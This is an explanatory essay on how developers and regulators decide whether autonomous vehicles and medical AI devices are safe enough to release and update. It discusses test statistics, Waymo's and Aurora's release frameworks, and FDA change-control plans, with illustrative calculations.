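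Simulation works only if the simulator reproduces whatever would make the real car fail. If it leaves out the glare of headlights on a wet road, a billion simulated miles will provide no evidence about glare. Comparisons with reality are also subject to the rule of three. If simulation and track tests agree in 300 out of 300 runs, the simulator may still be wrong in up to 1% of similar cases, and testers can't stage cases they haven't thought of.

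Tests of this kind are much better at exposing a bad system than at confirming a good one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of 14 basic driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. At that rate, a 1,000-mile test would have a 95% chance of including at least one crash. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous scenarios, which is a good reason to run them even if they can't establish a very low failure rate.

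Developers can also test the software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. Kusano and colleagues report that in these reconstructions, their model of an attentive driver responding to another road user's mistake prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. A driving system that does at least as well would avoid many deaths. However, the method assumes that the software will fail in the same situations that kill people today. Archives of human crashes contain many cases of drunk and distracted driving, but few failures like the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded its record of a pedestrian's movement when it switched between classifying her as a bicycle and as something else.

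Another option is to count less severe events. In the RAND figures, people reported about 71 injuries for every death, so a developer needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its software matches the human injury rate. To infer the death rate, the developer must assume that the software would produce a similar ratio of injuries to deaths. A car that brakes well in slow traffic but occasionally fails to detect a stationary lorry on a fast road could cause few injuries and many deaths.

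The last option is to release the system on a small scale and expand as good results come in. Kalra and Paddock considered such pilot studies potentially essential because they expected some uncertainty to remain after every other test. A small release still exposes the first passengers, and everyone around them, to a risk that the developer has not yet measured. It also assumes that early results apply to later stages. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe an early driverless deployment in San Francisco that began in areas where human drivers crash less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars drove more in crowded districts, and the human crash rate on the streets they used was over 30% above the county average. Even an excellent record in the quieter areas would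 have been weak evidence of safety in the busier ones.

### The record of a driverless fleet

Staged release has produced the largest body of evidence so far. Waymo's September 2026 update covers 271 million miles without a human driver. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo puts the reduction in the most severe crashes at 95% (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*).

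Waymo published more detail for the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts, treating the human rate as known:

| Crashes, regardless of fault | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
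|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller, but still about 73%.

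Other limits are harder to remove. The human mileage data do not show the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly addresses the problem of old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Analysts also object that Waymo's fleet drives only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

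Waymo's results also varied by type of crash, which the averages don't show. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. They were in eight head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, while human drivers would have had about 11. That difference is too small to show an improvement.

Waymo employees did most of this research, though several of the studies passed peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provided an independent check in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, so the estimated reduction ranges from about 60% to 76%. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68%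 Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures show 79% fewer injury crashes there. The institute's overall reduction is smaller than Waymo's, which may partly reflect a different definition of a crash, but both analyses find a large reduction.

Researchers can't yet do the same for other fleets because US regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Scanlon and colleagues knew of no other developer that had published enough data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, but this comparison can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do.

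### From past versions to the next one

The evidence is strong that Waymo's service, as the company has run it so far, injures fewer people than average human drivers would on the same streets. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below the national average. It has only recently driven that far, and Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries.

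The figures also show why injuries are an uncertain guide to deaths. About one in 17 injury crashes among human drivers is serious or fatal, compared with one in 52 among Waymo's. A developer who had assumed that the human ratio applied to Waymo would, in this case, have overestimated its serious and fatal crashes by a factor of about three.

The record combines several years of software versions. It is evidence that the company will probably release another good version, but it doesn't measure how safe that version is. In the first quarter of 2026, the fleet drove about 45 million miles in its four established areas. If a new version ran on all these cars and doubled their rate of injury crashes, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the change after roughly 13 million miles, or about four weeks. Showing that the new version's death rate was no higher than the national rate would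 take nearly a year and a half, even if no one died, and by then the company would probably have replaced the software.

### Two conclusions from the same limit

People who hold the process perspective think this limit makes evidence about development indispensable. Aviation authorities reached the same conclusion decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidelines for airborne software, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". The guidelines call for good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* finds a similar tension in IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing at its highest integrity level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

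Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice provides far less assurance than is needed. The limit on what tests can show does not mean that process evidence can make up the difference. By their formula, a company that has completed 20 successful projects still has a one in 22 chance of missing its target on the next. This is a serious problem for the strong form of the process perspective, but not for the view that every release needs a disciplined process.

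People who hold the system perspective conclude that designers should require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for the British nuclear industry that bars anyone from assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 test demands without a failure can support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the required reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to machine learning when they propose guarding a model with simpler components.

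Adding a guard is the more promising response because it changes the target that tests have to reach, but it doesn't fully remove the limit. Butler and Finelli imagine redundant programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would most likely never see them fail together. If the engineers then assumed that the failures were independent, they would overestimate the whole system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. The guard therefore needs to be simple enough for engineers to justify it by analysis, or the claim about it has to stay modest.

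Even a modest claim about a monitor's reliability can greatly reduce the testing a model needs. If a monitor reliably caught nine out of ten of a driving model's potentially fatal errors, the model itself could make one such error per ten million miles, and 30 million miles without one would be enough to support that rate. A hundred test cars could drive this distance in about 16 months, which is possible, though slow for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

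## Which criteria should decide a release

Even if engineers knew how many people a car would injure, someone would still have to decide whether that number is acceptable. ISO 26262 specifies how to grade a hazard and what to do at each grade. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard sets no explicit limit on the risk that may remain. This caused little trouble for driver assistance, because the reference was a human driver who could overrule the system. A driverless car has no such driver, and the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving requires each manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria.

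### Four rules for acceptable risk

British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In a 1949 case, Edwards v National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. HSE has no formula for the cases in between. Inspectors usually compare the employer's measures with established good practice, but a new technology may have no established practice.

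A second rule requires a new system to be **at least as good as the existing one** overall. Engineers often use its French name, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB). *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which the new system must be safer than existing or previous systems.

**Positive risk balance** compares automated cars with human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it to a German ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if the system is expected to cause less harm than human driving.

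**Absence of unreasonable risk** is the usual rule in the United States, the EU and the ISO standards for cars. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) quotes the ISO definition of unreasonable risk as risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This leaves open which risks people should accept, and regulators use different tests. Under UN and EU rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Under US rules, the answer depends on how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the maker could feasibly remove the danger. The US regulator mostly applies these rules after release, by having manufacturers recall cars with a specific defect.

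The choice of human driver as a benchmark matters, because average drivers include drunk and distracted ones. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) identifies three incompatible standards in a single German regulation. One passage requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they can't rule out hazards to life and limb, a standard no car could meet. Another accepts the general risk typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for evidence that the car is safer than human-driven ones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is clearer, requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

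A manufacturer can often choose which rule to use when deciding a release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that ISO 21448 lists ALARP, GAMAB and positive risk balance as possible bases for an acceptance criterion.

### A car that injures fewer people but more cyclists

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, including 100 cyclists. A driverless fleet that did the same driving would injure 500 people, including 150 cyclists. The engineers know that more cyclists are injured because the cameras detect bicycles beside a turning car too late. An extra sensor would cut injuries to cyclists to 90 and the total to 440, and would cost £6 million a year.

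To apply the rules, we also assume that careful and competent drivers would injure 450 people and that a rival's driverless fleet, already in service, would injure 400. All these numbers are invented. The last row of the table comes from a 2020 ethics report for the European Commission. The report recommended that no category of road user face more risk, even if total harm falls.

| Rule | Comparison | Without the sensor | With the sensor |
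|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Average human drivers: 1,000 injuries | Release | Release |
| Absence of unreasonable risk, EU and UN wording | Careful and competent drivers: 450 injuries | Refuse | Release |
| Absence of unreasonable risk, US practice | A known defect with a feasible remedy | Probably refuse | Probably release |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The cost of the sensor and the harm it prevents | Refuse, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | Release, if no other reasonable measure remains |
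| At least as good as the existing system | The rival fleet: 400 injuries | Refuse | Refuse |
| No group worse off | Cyclists under human drivers: 100 injuries | Refuse | Release |

ALARP is stricter here than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If preventing an injury is worth £50,000, the sensor's 60 prevented injuries are worth £3 million a year, half of what it costs, so it would fail an ordinary analysis. Under ALARP, the company has to fit it unless a ratio of two to one counts as gross disproportion, and the ratio that HSE counts as gross is higher where the risk is larger. But ALARP alone doesn't require the car to be safer than a human driver. A fleet that injured 1,200 people could pass if nobody could improve it at a reasonable cost.

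GAMAB gives an odd result if the benchmark is the best fleet in service. It would exclude a company whose cars injure fewer than half as many people as human drivers do, because a rival's cars injure slightly fewer. Under HSE's approach, by contrast, a high standard at a few employers does not become the legal standard for everyone else.

The US practice depends on whether engineers can identify a defect. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines a fleet that drives as well as an average 18-year-old. If such a fleet replaced most other cars, it could make the roads more dangerous without having a specific defect that would justify a recall. The same rule would probably stop our hypothetical fleet because of its turning problem, even though it halves injuries.

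The hardest question is whether to release the fleet before the company has fitted the sensor. If fitting it takes six months and human drivers keep driving until then, they will injure 500 people, 50 of them cyclists. The fleet without the sensor would injure 250, 75 of them cyclists. Waiting would therefore spare 25 cyclists but lead to 275 more injuries among other people. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves as essentially arguing for early release whenever deaths measurably fall. The Commission's ethics report supports waiting. A company can avoid part of this conflict by starting in districts where few people cycle, but it would then prevent fewer injuries.

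### Objections to a single net-risk figure

Koopman and the law professor William Widen accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition for release but not a sufficient one, partly because nobody can measure it when a service starts. When they wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each, far too few to compare their death rates with those of human drivers. Forecasts from early crashes also tend to assume that crashes are independent, but a faulty update could cause many severe crashes at once in a fleet where every car runs the same software.

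The human benchmark is hard to get right too. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A company that drove only on the safest type could therefore look several times safer than the state's average driver without driving any better.

Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". For example, average cars might have 100 crashes over some distance, and automatic emergency braking might reduce this to 70. If a company then adds a computer driver that raises the number to 90, it can truthfully report 10% fewer crashes than average, although its customers would be safer driving the same car themselves. There is some evidence that this can happen. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early adopters of a driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

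A net figure also does not show who bears the risk. Goodall gives the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but people may reasonably reject it because many of those pedestrians never chose to use the technology.

In his essay, Koopman proposes replacing the single figure with a set of constraints, all of which a car has to meet. He borrows the idea of "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested looking for a solution that is good enough in every required respect instead of the best on one measure. Besides positive risk balance, the constraints include:

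- defensive driving as good as a competent professional's
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group
- no defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- no unjustified traffic violations, and nothing that could cost a human driver their licence
- conformance to the industry's safety standards
- no increase in the danger of transport as a whole, for example by drawing passengers away from safer trains

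The car doesn't have to be perfect on any of these, but an excellent crash rate can't make up for running red lights.

This deals with the cyclists better than a net figure does, but the constraint on groups is difficult to test. If a company divides road users into 20 groups and checks each for an increase in injuries at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nobody's risk has changed, assuming the checks are independent. It could also easily miss a real increase in a small group, such as wheelchair users, because it will have so few crashes to count. The company needs to choose the groups before it sees the results, and to examine how the car behaves near them as well as counting injuries.

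Engineers can do part of this work before release. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" acceptance criteria, which require data from real operation, from "scenario-based" ones. For each scenario, such as a right turn beside a bicycle, engineers can estimate how often it occurs, how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* multiplies these three estimates and adds up the results across scenarios to get the total risk. A company that calculates its total this way already has the share of the risk that falls on cyclists, so it could easily report both.

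### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's approval guidelines go further than a net figure. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between overall crash statistics and good behaviour in individual situations a false one, and the company's reviewers use both. They judge each release on twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What the reviewers assess |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether teams have finished the hazard analyses and met the resulting safety requirements, and how thorough the work is |
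| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and how serious the consequences would be |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system has passed the tests for each requirement, and how much risk comes from any it has not passed |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and likely injuries in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive driver; each group of scenarios has a minimum score |
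| 5. Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| 6. Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, including delays to others and stops near fast roads |
| 7. Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and predicted rates of compliance with the most important rules |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, in a qualitative analysis that draws on all the other criteria |
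| 9. High severity | Performance in foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Whether teams have dealt with all relevant software bugs, judging each by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps in the requirements; any risk that stays above "very low" needs individual review and a deadline |
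| 12. Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and respond, if necessary by suspending it |

System safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety are largely criteria for the company's processes. Most of the others concern how the car behaves.

Each of Waymo's criteria has its own targets. Reviewers use judgement to combine the results and can give some criteria more weight than others. A shortfall on one indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. Waymo often introduces a new criterion for information only, and may add it to the formal review once the method has matured. The reviewers also see a report on whether the new software has improved on the last version, and separate reviews cover whether operations and incident teams are ready.

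Three groups within Waymo share the decision. Each method's owner runs it, proposes its targets and reports on the release. A Steering Committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

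If this board reviewed our invented fleet, the predicted collision rate would look excellent. The analysis of vulnerable road users should reveal the problem with cyclists, and so should the collision tests if they include the turning manoeuvre. The board could refuse the release, limit it to certain areas or accept the risk, but the guidelines don't determine which it should choose.

### The review and the safety case

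Waymo separates this review from its safety case. The reviewers evaluate one version of the product at one point in time. In the safety case, Waymo justifies the framework it uses to judge every release. It must argue that the criteria are reasonable and that its method of measuring each one is credible. For example, the reviewers might find that a version reached the required score in scenarios with cyclists. Waymo would have to explain in the safety case why that score, in those scenarios, is good evidence of safety.

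The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the methods. The method owners check the descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Using the same framework for each release is a sensible way to avoid repeating the whole argument, but it also means a mistake in the framework can affect every release. If the standard scenarios left out bicycles beside a turning car, successive versions could pass with the same weakness.

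### Criteria without public thresholds

The guidelines contain no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first settle which metrics to use. Waymo has explained elsewhere how it sets some of its targets and described the attentive driver it uses as a benchmark in collision tests. Outsiders can therefore learn what the company measures, but not what result would stop a release.

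The strongest reply to critics of net risk is that a single figure, though crude, lets an outsider with the data check whether a company has met it. A long list of criteria with private thresholds leaves much more to the developer's judgement. Two boards could apply Waymo's twelve criteria in good faith and reach opposite decisions about a fleet that endangers cyclists. Koopman's constraints have a similar weakness, since he gives no number for a "substantive" increase in a group's risk. He does want stakeholders to have a say in the thresholds, and in conference slides he recommends that companies state their release criteria in advance and track the metrics (Koopman, 2024).

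A published limit would not be enough, because the amount of evidence that a system meets it also matters. ISO 21448 distinguishes the acceptance criterion from the validation target, the value a company uses to argue that it has met the criterion. A company might promise no more than one injured cyclist per million miles, which takes about three million miles without such an injury to support, but set a validation target of only 100,000 miles. A car that injured cyclists at ten times the promised rate would then have a good chance of passing.

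Companies could also stop a release that fails certain criteria. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, proposes "evidence gates" that developers apply before moving to the next stage. The gates cover criteria such as the quality of the scenarios, how well the simulation suits its purpose, and whether the tested system matches the one to be released. They combine criteria that participants reported separately, so they don't describe any one company's practice.

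It may be too early to fix thresholds for all twelve of Waymo's criteria, and a poorly chosen number could encourage companies to improve the score instead of the car. These concerns are weaker reasons for keeping every threshold private. A company could publish its limits for a few outcomes the public cares about, such as injuries to cyclists, and the evidence it requires for each.

### Aurora's safety-case framework

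Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in the United States, builds the release decision around the safety case itself. Aurora has published the top four levels of its framework. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five claims support it:

| Principle | Claim |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation. |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks or fails. |
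| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves every safety issue it finds that poses an unreasonable risk. |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. |
| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy. |

Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, explain how Aurora adapts this framework to each use. While a human operator sits in the cab, the safety case includes claims about hiring and training operators. For driverless operation, the company replaces those claims with others, such as the claim that the lorry can reach a safe state by itself after a fault. Each claim has a single owner, who is responsible for completing the evidence.

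Aurora said it would not launch its first driverless service until it had closed its safety case, meaning that it had completed the evidence for the claims. By the end of October 2024, it reported 97% on its readiness measure for the Dallas to Houston route. It launched in April 2025, and Beuse (2025) writes in *Guiding the Industry* that the company used the framework to validate its "Go" decision.

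Aurora's rule is simpler than Waymo's and, at least as written, stricter, because an open claim should delay a launch even if everything else looks good. But a figure of 97% doesn't show how much risk remains, since the missing 3% could include the hardest claims. Closing a claim also takes judgement, because the framework sets out what the company must show but deliberately not how, and the five main claims contain no numbers. To close the claim about normal operation for a fleet like the invented one, Aurora would first have to decide how many injured cyclists are compatible with "acceptably safe".

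Beuse and Lieu want every developer to share its safety case openly, but they oppose making safety cases mandatory, because companies might then write them only to satisfy a regulator. The Nimrod case shows that this danger is real. But voluntary publication lets each company choose how much to reveal. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) describes another internal body, a Safety Review Board of leaders from across the company, and a "Red Button" programme that lets employees raise safety concerns anonymously. An anonymous channel is especially valuable where thresholds are private, because an employee may be the only person outside the board who knows that a threshold is too lax.

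## Whether an update needs a new release decision

By the time a release board approves one version of a system, the developers are usually working on the next, and someone has to decide how much of the old approval still applies to it. A regulator or board can assess every significant change afresh, or it can authorise certain changes in advance if the developer makes them in an agreed way. Alternatively, the developer can continuously update the safety case so that it covers the version in use.

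Requiring a new assessment is the traditional approach and still the default for medical devices. In the United States, the maker generally has to file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This lets an outsider see evidence about the actual version before anyone uses it, but it delays updates. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*, the US regulator cleared 295 AI devices in 2025 and took 150 days on average. A maker that retrained its model every month would have about four newer versions waiting by the time the first was cleared, and patients would meanwhile be treated with the oldest.

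The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this definition must be. A provider could therefore write only "periodic retraining" and try to claim the exemption for every later update.

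### Tracing what a change affects

Under any of these approaches, engineers need to work out what a change affects, which is called change impact analysis. Suppose the maker of the software that flags bleeding on brain scans wants it to work with the hospital's new scanner. The engineers first list what will change, such as the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They then look for safety claims that depend directly on those things. One is the claim that the software finds enough bleeds, because its tests used the old scanners. Next they follow the safety argument upwards to claims affected indirectly. For example, the hospital may claim that a radiologist sees every urgent scan within ten minutes, which could become false if the new version raises more false alarms. For each claim, the engineers decide whether the old evidence still holds.

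In a neural network, engineers can rarely stop this tracing early. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output for scan *x*, a small change *δ* in the weights *w* changes the output by about ∇<sub>*w*</sub>*f*(*x*) · *δ*, which is the sum of each weight's change multiplied by how strongly the output depends on that weight. Scans from the old and new scanners pass through the same weights, so an update will rarely leave the outputs for the old scanners exactly the same. Most outputs barely change, but a scan that scored just above the alarm threshold may now score just below it. Engineers can freeze most of the network and retrain only a few layers, but if every scan passes through those layers, every result can still change.

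Even a cautious update can introduce new errors. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, compared two versions of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. The maker kept the old network, added a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined their outputs. The versions agreed on 290 of 300 patients. The published percentages imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. That looks like an improvement, but ten changed results are too few to be sure, and an average score would not show that two patients' diagnoses got worse.

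### Safety-case maintenance by hand

Standards such as ISO 26262 require developers to analyse the impact of a change and then update the safety case, but offer no concrete technique for doing so. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reports that safety engineers did this by hand, which was expensive and error-prone. It reviews 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, which describe 26 methods for automating some of the work. It found that 17 of the 26 could wrongly flag parts of a safety case that the change had not affected. The more accurate methods mostly handled narrow kinds of change or particular kinds of system.

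Flagging too many claims for review is safer than flagging too few, but it creates unnecessary work. Suppose a safety case has 400 claims, a change affects ten of them, and a tool flags 120. At an hour per claim, an engineer needs three weeks to check them all, and may start to skim after finding nothing wrong with the first fifty.

The review also found that fifteen of the methods identified only the claims that a change affects directly, and left people to trace the further consequences. Only two estimated how much a change mattered. Cârlan and colleagues knew of no method that dealt with changes in the assumptions about where people use the system, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner. After such a change, an engineer has to check every argument that depends on the assumption.

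For a retrained model, flagging nearly all the test results may be correct, because any of them could have changed. But if a separate component limits the model's commands to a fixed range, as in the drone described by Habli and colleagues, retraining doesn't affect the part of the safety case that proves the limit works. A system designed so that little depends on the model should therefore be safer and also easier to update, which is a considerable advantage for a company that releases software every few weeks.

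### Authorising changes in advance

The United States lets medical device makers agree on future changes with the regulator before they make them. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this power in 2022. The agency finalised its advice for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition in August 2025. A maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. If the maker can't resolve the FDA's objections to the plan, the FDA may authorise the device without it. Plans are optional, as FDA staff told manufacturers in a webinar (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025).

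Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the plan's three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact. The protocol has four components of its own. For the bleed detector, a plan might look like this (the details in the last column are invented):

| Part | What the maker sets out | For the bleed detector |
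|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A few specific, testable changes; whether software or people carry them out; whether they apply everywhere or only at certain sites; how often | Retrain at most twice a year, and support more CT scanners that meet a minimum image quality; the same update for every hospital |
| Protocol: data | Where new data will come from, how experts will establish the right answers, and how the test data will stay hidden from developers | Scans from at least five hospitals; two radiologists label each scan, and a third settles disagreements |
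| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | All the weights but not the architecture; retrain after collecting 10,000 new scans |
| Protocol: evaluation | Study design, metrics, statistical tests and pass marks | Sensitivity above 87%, and no more false alarms than before |
| Protocol: update procedures | How users will get and learn about the update, how the maker will monitor it, and when it will go back to the old version | Release notes, a new version number, and a fixed limit on missed bleeds |
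| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, including bias | More hospitals can use the detector, but it may get worse on the old scanners |

If a new version misses a pass mark, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test only if the cause is unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the testing equipment.

Changes under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is:

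- A maker plans to retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict a crisis before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.
- A plan lets a tool that analyses skin lesions run on more smartphones if their cameras are good enough. It doesn't cover a heat-sensing camera, or a version that patients use by themselves.
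- A plan for software that recommends ventilator settings lists retraining for a certain group of patients. The maker does retrain it, but has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. It needs a new submission, even though the change itself was on the list.

If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized. The agency also limits the use of devices updated under a plan as a basis for clearing other products. Many US devices get clearance by comparison with an earlier device. If the earlier device had a plan, the new one must be compared with the version the FDA originally authorised, unless the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission.

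A predetermined plan splits the release decision in two. The regulator judges the process before the new version exists, and the company later tests the version and decides whether it passed. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) identifies a weakness in this kind of advance approval. A claim about future versions is a claim about the retraining recipe that produces them, but neither the US nor the EU rules explicitly require an estimate of how often the recipe fails. A maker could estimate this by running the recipe repeatedly. If 30 trial runs all met the pass mark, the rule of 3/*n* would support a claim that fewer than one run in ten will fail. This is weak evidence for the cost of training 30 models, so each actual version must still be tested.

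### An update that passes on 500 cases and fails on 200

Suppose the plan for the bleed detector requires its sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that it flags, to stay above 87%. The company retrains the model and measures a sensitivity of 90%. Whether this is good enough depends on the number of bleeds in the test. For a measured share *p* on *n* cases, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is approximately

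*p* − 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Bleeds in the test | Flagged | Measured sensitivity | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 90% | 87.4% | Pass |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 85.8% | Fail |

The failure on 200 cases shows only that the test was too small to tell whether the new version is worse. With a measured 90%, the company needs about 385 bleeds to pass. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, that means collecting and labelling about 3,850 scans. The company also has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it kept adding scans and stopped as soon as the bound rose above 87%, the new version would have many chances to pass by luck.

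Even a test on 500 bleeds is rather imprecise. The detector must flag at least 449 of them to pass, so a version with a true sensitivity of exactly 90%, which would flag 450 on average, would fail about 40% of the time. A version with a true sensitivity of only 87% has about a 3% chance of passing, but if the company tried ten such versions, each on new test data, the chance that at least one passed would be more than one in four. A good plan should limit the number of attempts or make the pass mark stricter after each one.

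The overall figure may also not show whether the update achieved its purpose. If 50 of the 500 bleeds come from the new scanner, the detector could flag only 38 of those (76%) and 412 of the other 450, and still reach 90% overall. The FDA asks makers which subgroups they will evaluate, including different ways of acquiring the images. A separate requirement of 87% for the new scanner would guard against this, but it would take about 385 bleeds from that scanner alone, and there may not be that many yet.

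### What the plans have allowed so far

The maker of Fibresolve released version 2 under such a plan. The plan required sensitivity above 30%, specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears) above 80%, and statistical confidence that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Version 2 passed easily, with a sensitivity of 44.6% compared with 41.0% for version 1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better.

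The test was more lenient than this result suggests. If the test were large enough, a version that truly found 35% of cases instead of 41% could also pass, although it would miss about one in seven of the patients version 1 finds. The team, which includes people from the company that makes Fibresolve, reused the 300 patients from the original study. Comparing both versions on the same patients gives a more precise result, and none of these patients were in the training data. But the scans came from collections assembled between 2005 and 2018, so the test doesn't measure how version 2 performs with newer scanners or today's patients.

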